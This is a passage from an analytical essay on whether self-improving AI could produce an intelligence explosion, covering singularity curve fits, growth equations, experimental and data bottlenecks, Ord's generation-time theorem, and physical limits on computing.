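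A plain curve of this kind, fitted to population, put the singularity at 2078. Johansen and Sornette then added oscillations that get faster as the singularity approaches, which cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size. After repeating the fit with some data points left out, they settled on 2052, give or take ten years. The fit to the Dow Jones gave 2053. They took the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change rather than an infinite population. The change might be a severe recession, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, or the settlement of other planets. The same formula projected that the Dow Jones would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though Johansen and Sornette advised taking extrapolations closer to the singularity with a "hand-full of salt".

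Some of the improvement in fit comes from having more adjustable numbers in the formula. A more serious problem is that population growth peaked at about 2.1 per cent a year in 1970 and has slowed since. Johansen and Sornette treat this slowdown as the rounding-off that real systems show near a singularity. But if both acceleration and slowing support the theory, it is hard to see what population figures could have counted against it. Their estimated date for the singularity was also significantly different when they used only the figures up to 1970.

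In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published an earlier fit of the same type, in which the population became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The growth rate started to fall only ten years after publication, before the population had reached 4 billion, and demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad treats the case as a warning against projecting any period of accelerating growth into the future.

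This growth stopped accelerating because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer led to extra inventors. A company with more efficient AI could run more copies of it, so AI research would not be held back by a falling birth rate, though something else might limit it.

### West's cities

West, a theoretical physicist and former president of the Santa Fe Institute, reaches a similar conclusion from cities. With Luis Bettencourt and others he showed in 2007 that many features of a city vary as a power of its population:

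Y = Y₀ · N^b

Here Y might be the number of patents, N is the population and Y₀ is a constant. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, a paper on why nobody has detected alien civilisations, summarises findings that b is above 1 for wages, patents, disease and crime, but below 1 for roads and cables. If b is 1.15, for example, a city with twice as many people has about 2.2 times as many patents.

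West argues that a society living on such increasing returns grows towards a singularity, and that it avoids collapse only if a major innovation restarts the process. Each innovation has to come sooner than the last because the pace of life rises with the society's size. The episode notes for Complexity's *Geoffrey West on Scaling, Open-Ended Growth, and Accelerating Crisis/Innovation Cycles* describe an accelerating cycle that drives economies and ecosystems closer to the edge. West is less specific about dates than Johansen and Sornette, although Hinssen (2026), in *The Scaling Laws That Govern Everything, Including Companies*, introduces him as someone who thinks civilisation may be approaching its breaking point.

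Sean Carroll found West's argument more objective and believable than earlier talk of a singularity. On his website Preposterous Universe, he explains that West pointed to data on the pace of innovation and did not rely on any view of what AI is or might do.

The data are good, but they compare different cities at one time, whereas the forecast is about one society over many years. A big city can attract inventors from smaller ones, which the world as a whole cannot do. *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* examines whether a single city follows the same pattern as it grows, and finds that this depends on conditions. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) raise a theoretical doubt in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, which models inventions as combinations of earlier ones. A singularity can occur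 in their model when old technologies remain available for new combinations, and even then only under some conditions.

### The growth equation for self-improving AI

The equation that Johansen and Sornette used for population now serves as a model of AI that improves itself. It is usually written

dA/dt = kA^r

In the version Ord examines, A is the efficiency of AI software, which grows in a labour explosion. The constant k sets the pace, and r determines the shape of the curve. Growth is exponential if r is exactly 1 and singular if r is above 1. If r is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential.

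To see what r depends on, one can start from an equation for the growth of ideas that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents "stepping on toes". When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β represents "fishing out", in which new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. A larger β means this happens faster.

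If AI does all the research, L = C × A, where C is computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power is fixed, δ · C^λ is the constant k, and r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 only if λ is larger than β.

If λ = 0.8, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, who together do 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as much research. If β = 0.5, the next doubling of efficiency requires 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as much research as the last one, so it takes 1.41/1.74, or 0.81, times as long. Here r is 1.3 and growth is singular. If β = 1.0, the next doubling requires twice as much research and takes 1.15 times as long. Then r is 0.8 and there is no explosion.

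The difference looks small after one doubling but soon becomes very large. If the first doubling takes a year in each case, the equation gives these times:

| | r = 1.3 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 8 weeks | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| Time to grow about 1,000-fold | 4.7 years | 10 years | 20 years |

With r = 1.3, efficiency would become infinite after 5.3 years. With r = 0.8, it would never become infinite, but it would still improve a thousandfold in twenty years without any extra computing power. Sceptics who correctly reject an explosion could therefore still greatly underestimate how much AI will change.

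Ord doubts that singular growth would last, because the time each round of improvement takes (the generation time) would have to shrink towards zero. He finds it more plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over the work, continue for a while as a much faster exponential, and then flatten. The steep part of this S-curve might still carry AI far beyond human ability. He also warns that a limited stretch of data cannot show whether growth is singular, because the equation may change later. Forecasters have long had the same problem with logistic curves, and it affects believers and sceptics equally.

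### When falling productivity stops an explosion

The usual evidence for a large β is that researchers in many fields now achieve less for the same effort. Thorstad cites a 2020 review in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors every two years only by spending far more on research. *Against the singularity hypothesis* also reports that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of medical research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

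A researcher told Wiblin that some AI work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code, yet the field as a whole had advanced at a roughly constant pace.

Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the difficulty lies in the problem, not the researcher. That seems right, but falling productivity does not by itself rule out an explosion. Productivity falls whenever β is above zero, and growth can still be singular as long as β is smaller than λ.

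Bloom's chip figures show how much this matters. If progress was steady while productivity fell 18-fold, research effort must have risen about 18-fold. Over the same 43 years, a doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors by about three million. For growth to stay steady in Jones's equation, the extra effort has to cancel the extra difficulty exactly:

18^λ = 3,000,000^β

This makes β only about a fifth of λ. With λ = 0.8, r is about 1.6. Chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, but on this model they would still have improved explosively if each doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers at no cost, at least until some other limit stopped them.

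The comparison with chips has limits. Chip progress also needed increasingly expensive factories, and improving transistors is different from improving researchers. AI software might instead resemble medicine, where research productivity fell even further and treatments did not improve three-million-fold.

In principle one can estimate r for AI software in the same way, by comparing the growth in research effort with the growth in efficiency. If progress has been steady and efficiency has grown by a larger factor than effort, r is above 1. But the estimate depends heavily on how one divides the credit for progress between staff and computing power, because AI companies have increased both together. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's research team grew from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress, and the company appears to regard computing power as a much more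 important input than staff. Crediting all the progress to staff will make r too high, because self-improvement would multiply the AI researchers but not the computers they need for their experiments.

### Thorstad's other objections

A process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest parts allow. If nine-tenths of the work speeds up without limit and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad concludes that a single such bottleneck would slow self-improvement down, and he expects several, including the time it takes to build chip plants. However, AI research that ran ten times faster would still get through a decade of work in a year, so his example limits the size of an intelligence explosion more than it rules one out.

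*Against the singularity hypothesis* also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to increase it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. In chess and Go, this is partly because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Accuracy scores have a maximum, so they could not grow exponentially for long either.

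Thorstad makes a stronger case when he asks for positive evidence of sustained explosive growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Such a claim needs very good evidence. Chalmers had supported his proportionality thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between producing a computer and producing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it cannot show that returns will hold up over many rounds of improvement.

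Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. This is a larger concession than it sounds, because he is arguing against the prospect of AI that exceeds people by as much as people exceed mice. AI only somewhat better than the best human researchers could still transform a field if it were available in huge numbers.

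### How much AI speeds up AI research

When Thorstad wrote, there was little direct evidence of how far AI could speed up its own development. There is more now, but people often confuse the amount of code AI writes with the speed of AI research.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software. Neither that figure nor the eightfold rise in code per engineer measures the speed of research. If half of a 100-hour project were spent writing code, making the coding eight times faster would cut those 50 hours to about 6 and leave the other 50 unchanged. The project would take about 56 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. Wiblin likewise doubts that unlimited free code would necessarily double the speed of Anthropic's research.

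The rest of the work includes deciding what to try. Anthropic examined handpicked cases in which its researchers believed in hindsight that they had gone in the wrong direction, and found that Claude Mythos would have suggested a better one 64 per cent of the time. In cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well, Mythos did better only 20 per cent of the time. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how Mythos compares with a researcher who is choosing well, since it is easy to improve on a known mistake. Both figures are less certain because AI judged which direction was better.

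Evidence on the overall speed of progress comes from tests of finished models. On Anthropic's own index of capabilities, Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in three. Wiblin found this shocking at the time, but over the next two months progress returned to its earlier rate, even though the staff were using Mythos heavily in their research. He thinks the jump probably came from the model's size, rumoured to be about five times that of its predecessor. If so, it reflected more computing power rather than self-improvement, but he stresses that two data points are too few to settle this.

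METR's investigation covered a longer period and is stronger evidence. The 1.9-fold speed-up METR estimated is probably real, but far smaller than the eightfold increase in code.

Cheap AI labour can produce a one-off gain of this kind even if r is below 1. Evidence that r is above 1 would be a speed-up that kept increasing while computing power was held fixed, for example from 1.9 to 3 and then to 5. AI companies keep adding computing power, so their results do not isolate this effect, and METR's estimate is compatible with both r = 1.3 and r = 0.8.

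## The need for experiments and new data

Unlike most sciences, AI research runs nearly all of its experiments on computers. A biologist testing whether a drug lengthens the lives of mice has to wait for the mice to grow old, however fast the biologist thinks. Steven Pinker made this point about waiting against Aaronson's sped-up Einstein, and it is a natural objection for experimental scientists to raise to a rapid takeoff.

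Suppose a project has ten rounds, each with a month of thinking followed by a month-long experiment. The project takes 20 months. Someone who thinks a thousand times faster would still need ten months for the experiments, plus about seven hours for the thinking. To finish much sooner, the researchers would have to do fewer experiments, shorten them or run several at once. Thinking faster does not by itself make that possible, though thinking better might help.

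### Data that nobody has collected

Sabine Hossenfelder applies the objection to AI's own development. In her 2024 essay for Nautilus, she says Aschenbrenner underestimated two limits, energy and data. AI companies had already trained their models on much of what was online, and she calls absorbing sources such as Wikipedia and Google Books the easy part. The text that people add each day mostly keeps a model up to date and does little to make it more capable.

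She argues that the models need information that is not online. This includes tacit knowledge, which people have but have never written down, such as a mechanic's sense of how far a bolt will turn before the thread strips. It also includes properties of physical objects that no video shows. Better algorithms would learn faster from the existing data, but "a computer can't learn from what isn't there".

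Aschenbrenner answers that robots would collect the missing data. Hossenfelder replies that people would first have to build the robots, the factories that make them and the mines that supply the factories, which she expects to take decades. As an example of how slowly large projects move, she notes that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just on a plan for its next collider.

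Her central claim is correct. If two theories agree about everything that anyone has measured, no amount of thought about the measurements will show which is true. But this leaves open how much new data an AI would need. An apprentice picks up most of a trade's tacit knowledge in a few years, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would not need a vast amount either. Unlike an apprentice, it could also share what it learned with every copy of itself. Today's models need far more data for their initial training than a person needs to learn, so the argument is stronger against them than against AI in general.

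Hossenfelder has since become more impressed by self-improvement. In June 2026 the Hacker News commenter mdp2021 posted excerpts from a video in which she discussed a METR researcher's model, which predicted that AI could automate more than 99 per cent of AI research and development around 2032. She thought this would happen much sooner. She added that AI had not replaced scientists and had only automated the part where they try 700 things that don't work.

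### Systems that no shortcut predicts

Even a scientist who has all the data and knows a system's exact rules may be unable to work out quickly what the system will do. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist by training who founded the company that makes Mathematica, calls this computational irreducibility. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), he argues that it will prevent AI from ever completely solving science.

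His favourite example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. In the automaton known as Rule 30, each cell is black (1) or white (0). Its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its left and right neighbours:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

"Centre OR right" is 1 if at least one of those two cells is 1. XOR then gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. From a single black cell, the first five rows are:

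```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The left edge soon becomes regular, but the middle does not. MathWorld lists the centre column as starting 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Over the first billion steps, according to Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), the column contains 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones, close to the split expected from fair coin tosses.

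Rule 90 looks almost as simple as Rule 30 but behaves very differently. Each new cell is the XOR of its left and right neighbours in the row above. If the automaton starts from a single black cell, the pattern is always symmetrical, so the centre cell's two neighbours always match and the centre cell is white at every later step. So anyone can predict the billionth centre cell without running the automaton. Similarly, as Wolfram writes in Pioneer Works' *Picture This*, a formula predicts the position of an idealised planet. Rule 30 has no known formula of this kind. Finding its millionth centre cell requires applying the rule row by row, which takes roughly a trillion cell updates.

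Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for computing Rule 30. *A Dissection of NKS* (2013), a set of notes on Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*, calls the rule irreducible only "as far as anyone knows". Wolfram offered $10,000 for settling whether computing the nth cell of the centre column always takes at least about n steps, and another $10,000 for settling whether the column ever begins to repeat. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) treats the first question as still open. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the column never settles permanently on one colour, which rules out only the simplest kind of repetition.

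Wolfram's wider claim is even less certain. He holds that almost all systems with complicated behaviour perform equally sophisticated computations, so neither a brain nor an AI can systematically predict what they will do before they do it. In his book at Wolfram Science, he says only that he strongly suspects most complex-looking behaviour in nature is irreducible.

Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts. He trained one with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, each 64 cells wide, to predict how the pattern would continue. It got the simple regions right and the complicated ones only vaguely right. More training helped, but he doubted that training it further would help much. The network was tiny by present standards. A current language model would probably write a program that applied the rule and get every cell right. But the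 program would still take all the usual steps, so its success would not be evidence against his view.

Irreducibility limits people as much as machines, yet people have done a great deal of science. Wolfram explains this by "pockets" of reducibility, which are aspects of a system that people can predict with little computation even when the whole is unpredictable. For example, an engineer can calculate the lift on a wing without following every molecule of air. Wolfram expects AI to help find more of these pockets. The writer Gwern argues more generally that hard problems still allow large differences in ability between AI and people, and that small advantages can compound. An AI could therefore be far better at science than any person even if it could not predict Rule 30.

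The argument does matter for systems that nobody can simulate in enough detail, such as a tumour in a particular patient. If there is also no shortcut for predicting what such a system will do, the quickest way to find out is to watch it.

### How scientists choose between theories

Even completed experiments often fail to settle which theory is right. The physicist Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, described several such cases in *Michael Nielsen*, an April 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

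In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, and found no sign of it. Nielsen points out that the experiment ruled out only some theories of the ether and was not decisive for Einstein, though people often say that it disproved the ether and led him to special relativity. Michelson himself believed in the ether until he died, and Hendrik Lorentz kept it too, although he had many of the right equations. Around 1940 physicists measured muons, short-lived particles that form high in the atmosphere, and found that they decayed more slowly than older physics allowed, as relativity predicts. Nielsen thinks this would have been a massive setback for Lorentz's theory, but by then Lorentz was dead and most physicists had long accepted Einstein's.

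Nielsen's other example is the search for unseen planets. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers inferred that another planet was pulling on it, and they found Neptune. They explained Mercury's deviations the same way and named the inferred planet Vulcan, but it did not exist. Newton's theory of gravity was slightly wrong, and general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit. Nielsen says nobody could have told in advance which inference would succeed. He concludes that science has no standard procedure for choosing between theories, and that many people therefore have to pursue rival ideas for a long time.

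This is a problem for anyone who hopes to train AI on science the way developers now train it on programming, where a computer can check the answer. Nielsen's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, observed that infinitely many theories fit any experiment. He worried that a model trained on the planetary observations available in 1500 would keep adding circles to the old Earth-centred system. Nielsen thought one might force such a model towards simpler explanations, but Patel doubted that ordinary training would ever lead it to switch to a different theory.

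The history of relativity also gives some support to people who expect rapid progress. Physicists accepted the theory decades before the muon results, so good theorists can get well ahead of experiments. And if science needs many people to pursue unpromising ideas for years, huge numbers of AI systems could do this cheaply. But copies of one model might all rate the same ideas as unpromising. Nielsen suspects that the leading physicists of 1905 were partly held back by their own expertise, and models trained on the same literature could have a similar problem.

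Nielsen expects automation to move the bottleneck rather than remove it. Programmers he knows can now build a prototype in three hours that used to take three weeks, and they run short of good design ideas instead. Imperial College London's *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* reports the opposite in science, where AI makes ideas abundant and the bottleneck is finding out which of them to trust. Both may be right, since trying out a program takes much less time than testing a theory about the human body.

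### Generation time and Ord's theorem

Self-improvement comes in rounds. Researchers have an idea, test it and train a new model, and only then can that model start work on its successor. The equation dA/dt = kA^r instead treats improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately helping to produce the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The need for experiments limits how short the generation time can be, because if every round includes a month-long experiment, no round can take less than a month.

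Let Aₙ be an AI's capability after n rounds and Tₙ the time that the nth round takes. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
2. Aₙ grows without bound as n increases.

If the sum is infinite, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If Aₙ never passes some ceiling, even infinitely many rounds will not make it infinite. If the sum is finite and Aₙ has no ceiling, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and capability passes every level within that time.

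The total time is finite only if the rounds shorten fast enough. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2 years, but with rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit.

Ord uses two imaginary loops to show how sharp the first condition is. In one, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years from the start, it has 620 digits. Yet this loop never reaches a singularity. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The slightly larger exponent makes the total time finite, about 101 years, so A does become infinite, but it takes nine and a half years to rise by 10. Knowing whether growth is singular is therefore little help in predicting how fast it will be over the next decade.

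### What a minimum generation time rules out

Ord takes his main example from Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic complexity theory who had a degree in physics. Suppose AI does all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and its researchers run on those computers. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and so on:

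2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

At the end of the fourth year, speed would be infinite.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more gradual model in which the cost of computing initially halves every four years and a fixed annual budget adds artificial computer scientists to the human ones. If a year's budget could initially buy computing capacity equal to that of the whole human community of computer scientists, the model reaches infinity in under 5 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity and wrote that such results usually mean the equations have broken down. He still thought it very likely that growth would be at least 100-fold in those 11 years.

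Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and test a new chip. The doublings take two years, one year, six months, and then three months each. By the end of year four, speed has risen 32-fold instead of becoming infinite. But it is now doubling four times a year, which is 16-fold annual growth, so by the end of year six it has risen more than 8,000-fold.

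The length of the shortest possible doubling makes an enormous difference:

| Shortest possible doubling | Growth per year once it is reached | Time to grow about 1,000-fold at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 10 months |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 10 years |

A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity but not a rapid takeoff. If superintelligence needed a thousandfold gain in efficiency over human-level AI, a three-month minimum would still allow superintelligence within a few years, while a one-year minimum would not. Nobody knows how large a gain it would need. The example assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research, but Bloom's figures show that chipmakers have needed more and more research for each one.

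The actual minimum generation time depends on what the AI is improving. Ord's examples range from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for better training methods, to decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Each short loop affects only a small part of the whole, so he expects the short loops to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones advance too. He suggests that governments require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

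### Simulating an experiment

One way to speed up research is to replace experiments with calculations. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who popularised the idea of the singularity, made an early version of this reply in a 1993 essay, reproduced at *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He argues that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if's" in their heads, and that machines could run them faster still.

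Irreducibility is no objection to this, because a simulation goes through every step instead of taking a shortcut, but someone has to know what the steps are. A simulator that leaves out part of the physics will give wrong answers however fast it runs, and an AI that relies on those answers will reach wrong conclusions.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test of whether AI systems can cope with this. The system receives an unknown material, a simulator of how heat passes through it and the results of one real heating experiment. It may design four more experiments. It has to estimate three properties of the material, with a range for each, and predict a measurement that it cannot make. Sometimes the simulator leaves out something real, such as a glued joint or heat escaping through the sides. In those cases only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default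 settings. The best systems still needed real experiments, but five were enough for them to find out that their simulator was wrong.

Simulation works well in sciences where people know the basic equations and have enough computing power to solve them, which includes much of engineering, circuit design, and parts of astronomy and chemistry. It is much less useful in medicine and psychology. Nobody has equations that predict how a whole person will respond to a new drug, and collecting the data to write them would itself take many experiments.

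### Running many experiments at once

Another reply is that AI could run its experiments in parallel. Testing 1,000 catalysts for a week each would take about 19 years on one workbench, but only a week on 1,000 workbenches. This works well in chemistry, materials science and the study of proteins or cells in dishes, where the tests are cheap, small and independent.

In Ord's terms, parallel experiments increase the gain from each round without making the round shorter. If each round takes at least three months, quadrupling capability every round gives up to 256-fold growth a year, compared with 16-fold for doubling it. Rounds with a minimum length could never produce a singularity, but a rapid takeoff doesn't need one.

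Running experiments in parallel helps much less when each depends on the result of the last, or when a single experiment is inherently slow. Studying more mice at once, for example, does not make them age faster. Parallel work also helps little in fields where researchers share a few huge instruments, such as collider physics. In research on long-term drug safety, ageing and climate, waiting may remain the slowest step even with unlimited researchers.

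### Getting more out of existing data

Hossenfelder makes a good case that scientists already have more data than they have understood. Nobody can read the whole scientific literature, and she expects AGI to find a lot in it without doing any new research. It might notice that a drug which failed against one disease should work against another, or that mathematicians in one field have already solved a problem that is holding up a different field. It might even find correlations in old data that settle whether dark matter exists. Although she rejects an intelligence explosion, she concedes that this would bring huge progress in science and technology.

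For example, astronomers had measured the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein's theory explained it, so the evidence was available to anyone who could think of the theory. This reply fits astronomy, particle physics and genetics, which have large archives of measurements. It fits medicine less well, because doctors choose treatments according to how ill their patients are, and researchers often can't separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of that choice using medical records alone.

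AlphaFold supports both sides. It learned to predict the shapes of new proteins without a laboratory. But Nielsen calls it mainly a story of data acquisition, since biologists had spent decades and several billion dollars determining the roughly 180,000 structures it learned from. The AI accounted for a tiny fraction of the total investment. A field without such a collection cannot repeat the success with better AI alone.

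Mathematics needs no measurements, so it shows how fast AI can progress when it doesn't have to wait for experiments. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that AI had helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a major step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof of the full hypothesis followed 45 days later, and independent groups confirmed it the next day. In most laboratory sciences, repeating an important experiment would take longer than that.

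### Improvement through software alone

The most important reply concerning an intelligence explosion is that AI only has to do AI research to improve itself, not master biology or robotics. The experiments in AI research are training runs. Anthropic, whose models already write most of its new code, does not regard full recursive self-improvement as inevitable but thinks it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

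Experiments on AI software can be very short. Hossenfelder's video describes a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent changes the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes, keeps the change if the result is better, and starts again. At that rate it could try nearly 300 changes a day. Testing that many changes one after another for their effect on a mouse's lifespan would take centuries.

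The results of a five-minute test on a small model may not hold for a large one, though, and the large one still takes months to train. Researchers can test many ideas on small models and combine the best of them in the next large run, but they eventually have to do that run, so software research also has a minimum generation time. Because computing power is limited, running more large experiments in parallel means making each of them smaller. AI might shorten the large runs by finding more efficient methods. How much it could shorten them is unknown, and this matters more to the speed of a takeoff than whether the growth curve has a singularity.

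Hossenfelder's argument also applies to what the improved AI would be good at. Software research might produce a model that learns from much less data, but it cannot supply data that nobody has collected. An AI far ahead of people in mathematics and computing would probably still have to learn surgery or farming partly by practising them. A very efficient learner might need only a few months of practice, but it could not speed those months up.

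## Energy, factories and the physical limits of computing

Software research needs chips and the electricity to run them. Physics limits how much computing can be done with a given amount of energy or matter, and industrial capacity limits how quickly AI companies can get more of either. People often conflate these two limits. The physical limits are so remote that they would hardly slow AI in the coming decades, but shortages of turbines and memory chips are already delaying construction.

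### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy a computer must spend to erase one bit. Before the erasure the bit is either 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in both cases. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the difference has to survive somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, as heat. The smallest possible amount is

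E = kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The factor ln 2, about 0.69, comes from the bit's two possible values. At room temperature E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a recent training run for a leading model took around 10²⁶ calculations. If each calculation erases a thousand bits (a rough guess), Landauer's minimum energy for the whole run is about 80 kilowatt-hours, which an average American home uses in under three days.

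Real chips need far more energy than the minimum. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres with satellite images and permits, estimates that the world's largest AI site in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Its computers can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW) and do the work of 1.475 million Nvidia H100s, the industry's standard chip for comparison, which is about 845 watts per H100. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so even with every chip at full speed, the same training run would take about 23 million kilowatt-hours, some 300,000 times the minimum.

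Chips are closing this gap slowly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while its *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for the power record at ten months. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt doubles about every 23 months. At that pace, chips would reach Landauer's minimum in about 35 years.

Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that Landauer's minimum energy applies only to operations that lose information. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because the output always reveals the input. AND does lose some, since an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only reversible operations, which lose no information. Such a computer could in principle use less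 energy than Landauer's formula seems to require, but today's AI chips don't work this way.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody knows how many calculations it performs, but a common rough estimate is also 10¹⁵ a second. If that is right, the brain is about 40 times as efficient as the hardware at Colossus 2, but still uses several thousand times the minimum energy, on the same guess about erased bits. So there is room for AI to become much more efficient, and the brain already achieves human-level intelligence with less energy per calculation.

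### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated how fast any computer of a given size could run. To do a step of computing, a physical system has to change from one state to another that a measurement could tell apart from it. In quantum mechanics this takes a time of at least πħ/2E, where E is the system's average energy. A computer can therefore do at most

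2E / πħ

operations a second. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each of them then runs more slowly.

Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" is a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², its mass is equivalent to about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and that energy limits it to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. It can store about 10³¹ bits, a limit set by the number of distinct states its matter can take in that volume.

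Ordinary laptops operate far below this limit. Almost all their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it does no computing, and they use billions of electrons to store each bit. Lloyd points out that nobody may ever reach the limits, however ingenious computer designers become. A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, argues that gravity makes the limit a thousand times lower for a parallel computer and a billion times lower for a serial one.

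These corrections make little difference to a forecast. Colossus 2 does about 1.5 × 10²¹ calculations a second. If the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach Lloyd's limit for one kilogram in about 57 years. With a limit a billion times lower, it would take about 40 years. Both figures are rough because a calculation on an H100 is more complicated than one of Lloyd's operations. The pace would presumably change for some other reason long before either limit was reached.

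### Computers that become black holes

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Dan Roberts, a physicist who moved into AI research, asks what would happen to an AI that kept adding servers to itself. He wrote the essay when GPT-4 was among the best models available.

A mass M becomes a black hole if it fits inside a radius of 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant. Doubling the number of servers in a pile doubles their mass and therefore this critical radius, but the pile's own radius grows by only about 26 per cent. A large enough pile would therefore become a black hole. Roberts estimates that this would take roughly 10³⁷ servers, each weighing 130 kilograms and holding eight chips. Together they would weigh as much as several hundred million Suns. The whole Earth has enough mass for only about 5 × 10²² servers.

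Roberts also lists more immediate obstacles. A computer able to train the leading models of the time cost about $100 million. If each generation costs ten times as much as the last, the world can afford about five more before the cost of a single generation exceeds the world's annual output. He cites estimates that silicon transistors can shrink by only another factor of four before heat causes errors. Larger sites also put chips further apart, which increases the delay between them because signals cannot travel faster than light.

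He concludes only that the cycle of self-improvement has to stop, because computing cannot be unlimited. This matters to people who imagine AI as an all-powerful god, but he thinks it probably makes no practical difference to anyone who sees AI as a technology, even an incredibly transformative one.

That seems right. The limits refute singular growth, taken literally, but hardly anyone defends that. They would count against a rapid takeoff only if superintelligence needed more computing than physics allows, and nothing suggests that it does. If superintelligence required a thousandfold gain in computing over human-level AI, Landauer's minimum would allow about 300 times that gain, and Lloyd's limit would allow vastly more. As with any S-shaped curve, a distant ceiling has little effect on early growth.

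### Aschenbrenner's power forecast

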